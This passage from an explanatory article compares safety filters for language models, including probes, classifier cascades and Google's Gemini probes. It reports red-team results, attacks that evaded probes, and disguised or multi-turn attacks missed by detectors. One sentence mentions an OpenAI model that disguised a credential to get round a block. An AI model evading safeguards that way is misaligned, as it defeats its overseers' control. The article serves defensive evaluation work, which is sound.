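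$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.2. The classifier's score therefore can't cancel a strong probe score as easily as it could in a cascade that requires the two to agree.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than the errors of two separate classifiers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated. This agrees with Yang's finding that different kinds of filter complement each other. A designer still has to count the attacks that both miss, because the correlation between scores doesn't measure how often that happens.

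Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed found an exception. On ordinary prompts, their probe had a 93% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attack designed to get past it. They used a small model from 2023 and gave the attacker direct access to the probe's verdicts, which users of a commercial model don't have. Still, the probe's accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't predict how well it would resist attack.

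### How much the new system improved

The next table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to the version with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
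| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive design. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges ended in a refusal. The rate counts every refusal, including correct ones, so the share of harmless requests refused is at most 0.05%.

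Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That overstates the effect of the new design, because the original figure came from a different set of rules and a sample of only 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

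Testers sent 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours to attack the final system, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the old one. At the old system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between the tests.

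A testing programme can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. No participant in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless computer code.

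A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would find the harmful passage, but a single high-scoring token among the 900,000 harmless ones could cause a false alarm.

The probe design Google selected for further tests is a compromise. It uses learned weights to compute a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. The "disguised attacks" are requests that another model rewrote as stories to hide their purpose.

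| Detector | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
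| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected design used only short prompts for training.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model judge. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Referring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either detector alone. A cascade could also do slightly better than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped. Unlike Anthropic's system, this one acts on a high probe score without a second check, so it cannot correct a false alarm when the probe is confident.

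The work helped Google put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. But the selected probe missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and more than 40% of disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They also tested the probes only on prompts, so a product needs another sensor for harm that first appears in the answer.

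### Removing one placement at a time

A designer can find out what each placement contributes by running the same attacks on the full system and on versions with one placement switched off. The designer should record both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests in each comparison.

Adding placements in a fixed order is a less reliable way to measure how much each one contributes. Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier first, which reduced successful attacks by 12 percentage points, and then the output classifier, which reduced them by another 1.5. If they had added the output classifier first, its reduction would have included every attack that both could stop.

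Removing one placement at a time can also understate the value of placements that duplicate each other. Suppose two filters catch the same 900 of 1,000 attacks. Switching off either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but switching off both lets 900 more attacks through. A designer should therefore also switch off pairs that may duplicate each other.

These tests need many attempts because the remaining failure rates are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful attacks from 0.5% to 1%, a designer needs about 4,700 attempts on each version.

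The attacks should target the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven protections around a small model and compared the measured results with estimates based on each protection alone. The estimates were too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. For example, the estimated refusal rate for harmless test prompts was 60%, but the combined system refused 83%. Such estimates can fail partly because protections run in sequence, so one that alters the prompt changes the input to the next. The size of the gap may differ in modern systems, but the result shows that estimates based on separate tests can be misleading.

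Testing with one kind of attack isn't enough either. Under one attack method, the strongest of seven protections cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. A different method succeeded against that protection 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Somebody should also check the automated grading. In the tests of Anthropic's prototype, many of the best-scoring attacks had produced long answers that mentioned enough of the expected terms. Others had reworded the question until it was almost harmless. The grading counted these as successes, but it greatly overstated how useful many of the answers would have been to an attacker.

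### Real traffic and late harm

Public test sets rarely resemble a product's real traffic, so a designer has to measure refusals on that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues first ran their system in shadow mode, where it scores conversations without blocking any. This is safe to do before launch, but measuring a low refusal rate takes a large sample. At a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations would contain two or three refusals on average, too few to estimate the rate. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 50, give or take 14.

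The attack set should include harmful content that appears late in a prompt or response. Google's probe with a learned weighted average missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those in long prompts, so a test without long prompts would have hidden the problem. For responses, the designer can place harmful passages near the beginning, middle and end of long answers and record how many harmful tokens reach the user before the system stops the output.

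Counting alarms alone would not show which ones came too late. In tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed, since the harmful information may come before the flag.

Referring a case to a human also counts as a success only if somebody acts on it. One of Yang's judges asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Changing how such requests were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions.

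### Why replayed responses can mislead

Replaying recorded responses takes little compute, and it works reasonably well for a monitor that can only stop a response, because the monitor can't change the text before the stop. This is why Sharma and colleagues could estimate late blocks by cutting recordings short. But a replay won't reveal a delay or bug in the live software, such as the one that let 128 extra tokens through.

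Steering and backtracking change what the model writes next, so recordings can't show their full effect. Suppose a recorded response turns harmful at token 100, and steering would have changed the model's activations at token 40. In a live run, the text after token 40 would have been different. Applying the steering correction to the recorded activations shows that it lowers the probe's reading, but not whether the next sentence would be harmless. A recording from a model that never backtracks doesn't show what backtracking would have deleted or what the model would have written instead.

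Replay can also make a combination look much better than it is. Suppose a monitor misses 100 of 1,000 recorded harmful responses, and steering prevents 800 of the 1,000 in a separate live test. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an estimate of 20 harmful responses getting past both. This assumes that the two measures fail independently, but they may rely on similar signals. If the monitor misses 80 of the 200 responses that steering fails to prevent, four times as many will get through as estimated.

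The designer therefore has to generate new responses with every measure switched on, several times per request because sampling is random. Tests of agents should continue after a block, because an agent may try another route, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised a credential. A replay would count the first block as a success. A closed environment with fake accounts and data lets the designer measure the harm at the end of the task without risking real damage.

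Shadow mode similarly can't show how users would respond to a refusal, because nobody receives one. Some would reword a harmless question and succeed on the second try, while an attacker would use the refusal to improve the next attempt. After testing in a closed environment, a company can switch the measures on for a small random share of users and compare their conversations with everyone else's.

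### How failures show up in use

Reviewers can detect late blocks by marking where the harm began in each response and measuring the gap between that point and the logged stopping point. The average gap can look fine even when a few responses run on for hundreds of tokens, so the longest gaps need attention too. If the gap grows for every kind of harm, the likely cause is a slower server or a faster model. If it grows for only one kind, the monitor probably needs more text to recognise that harm.

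A rise in refusals can come from any placement, so the logs should record which placement made each decision. The cause may be a change in the users or in the model behind a filter. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless actions and missed 95 of 560 harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 76 false alarms and missed 21 harmful actions. A company that switched between these versions without retuning the filter would see a large change in refusals even if its traffic stayed the same.

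Such a switch can happen unintentionally. Yang's software requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field in the call records. A product should therefore log which version answered.

Shared blind spots are harder to find because no filter raises an alarm. A designer can estimate their size by comparing a filter with a separate review of the same conversations. Suppose the filter finds 80 harmful conversations, the review finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The filter caught two-thirds of the conversations the review found. If it caught the same share of all harmful conversations, there are about 120 in total. Together the two methods found 100, so both missed about 20. If they tend to miss the same cases, the number missed is higher.

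The review should therefore work as differently from the filters as possible. It can run after the response, as Claude's self-assessment does.

A filter that isn't running raises no alarms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological-weapons classifiers were off for these chats over 11 months. Testing the classifiers themselves couldn't have revealed this, because the traffic never reached them. A company can guard against such gaps by regularly sending known test requests through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and checking that each one triggers the filter.
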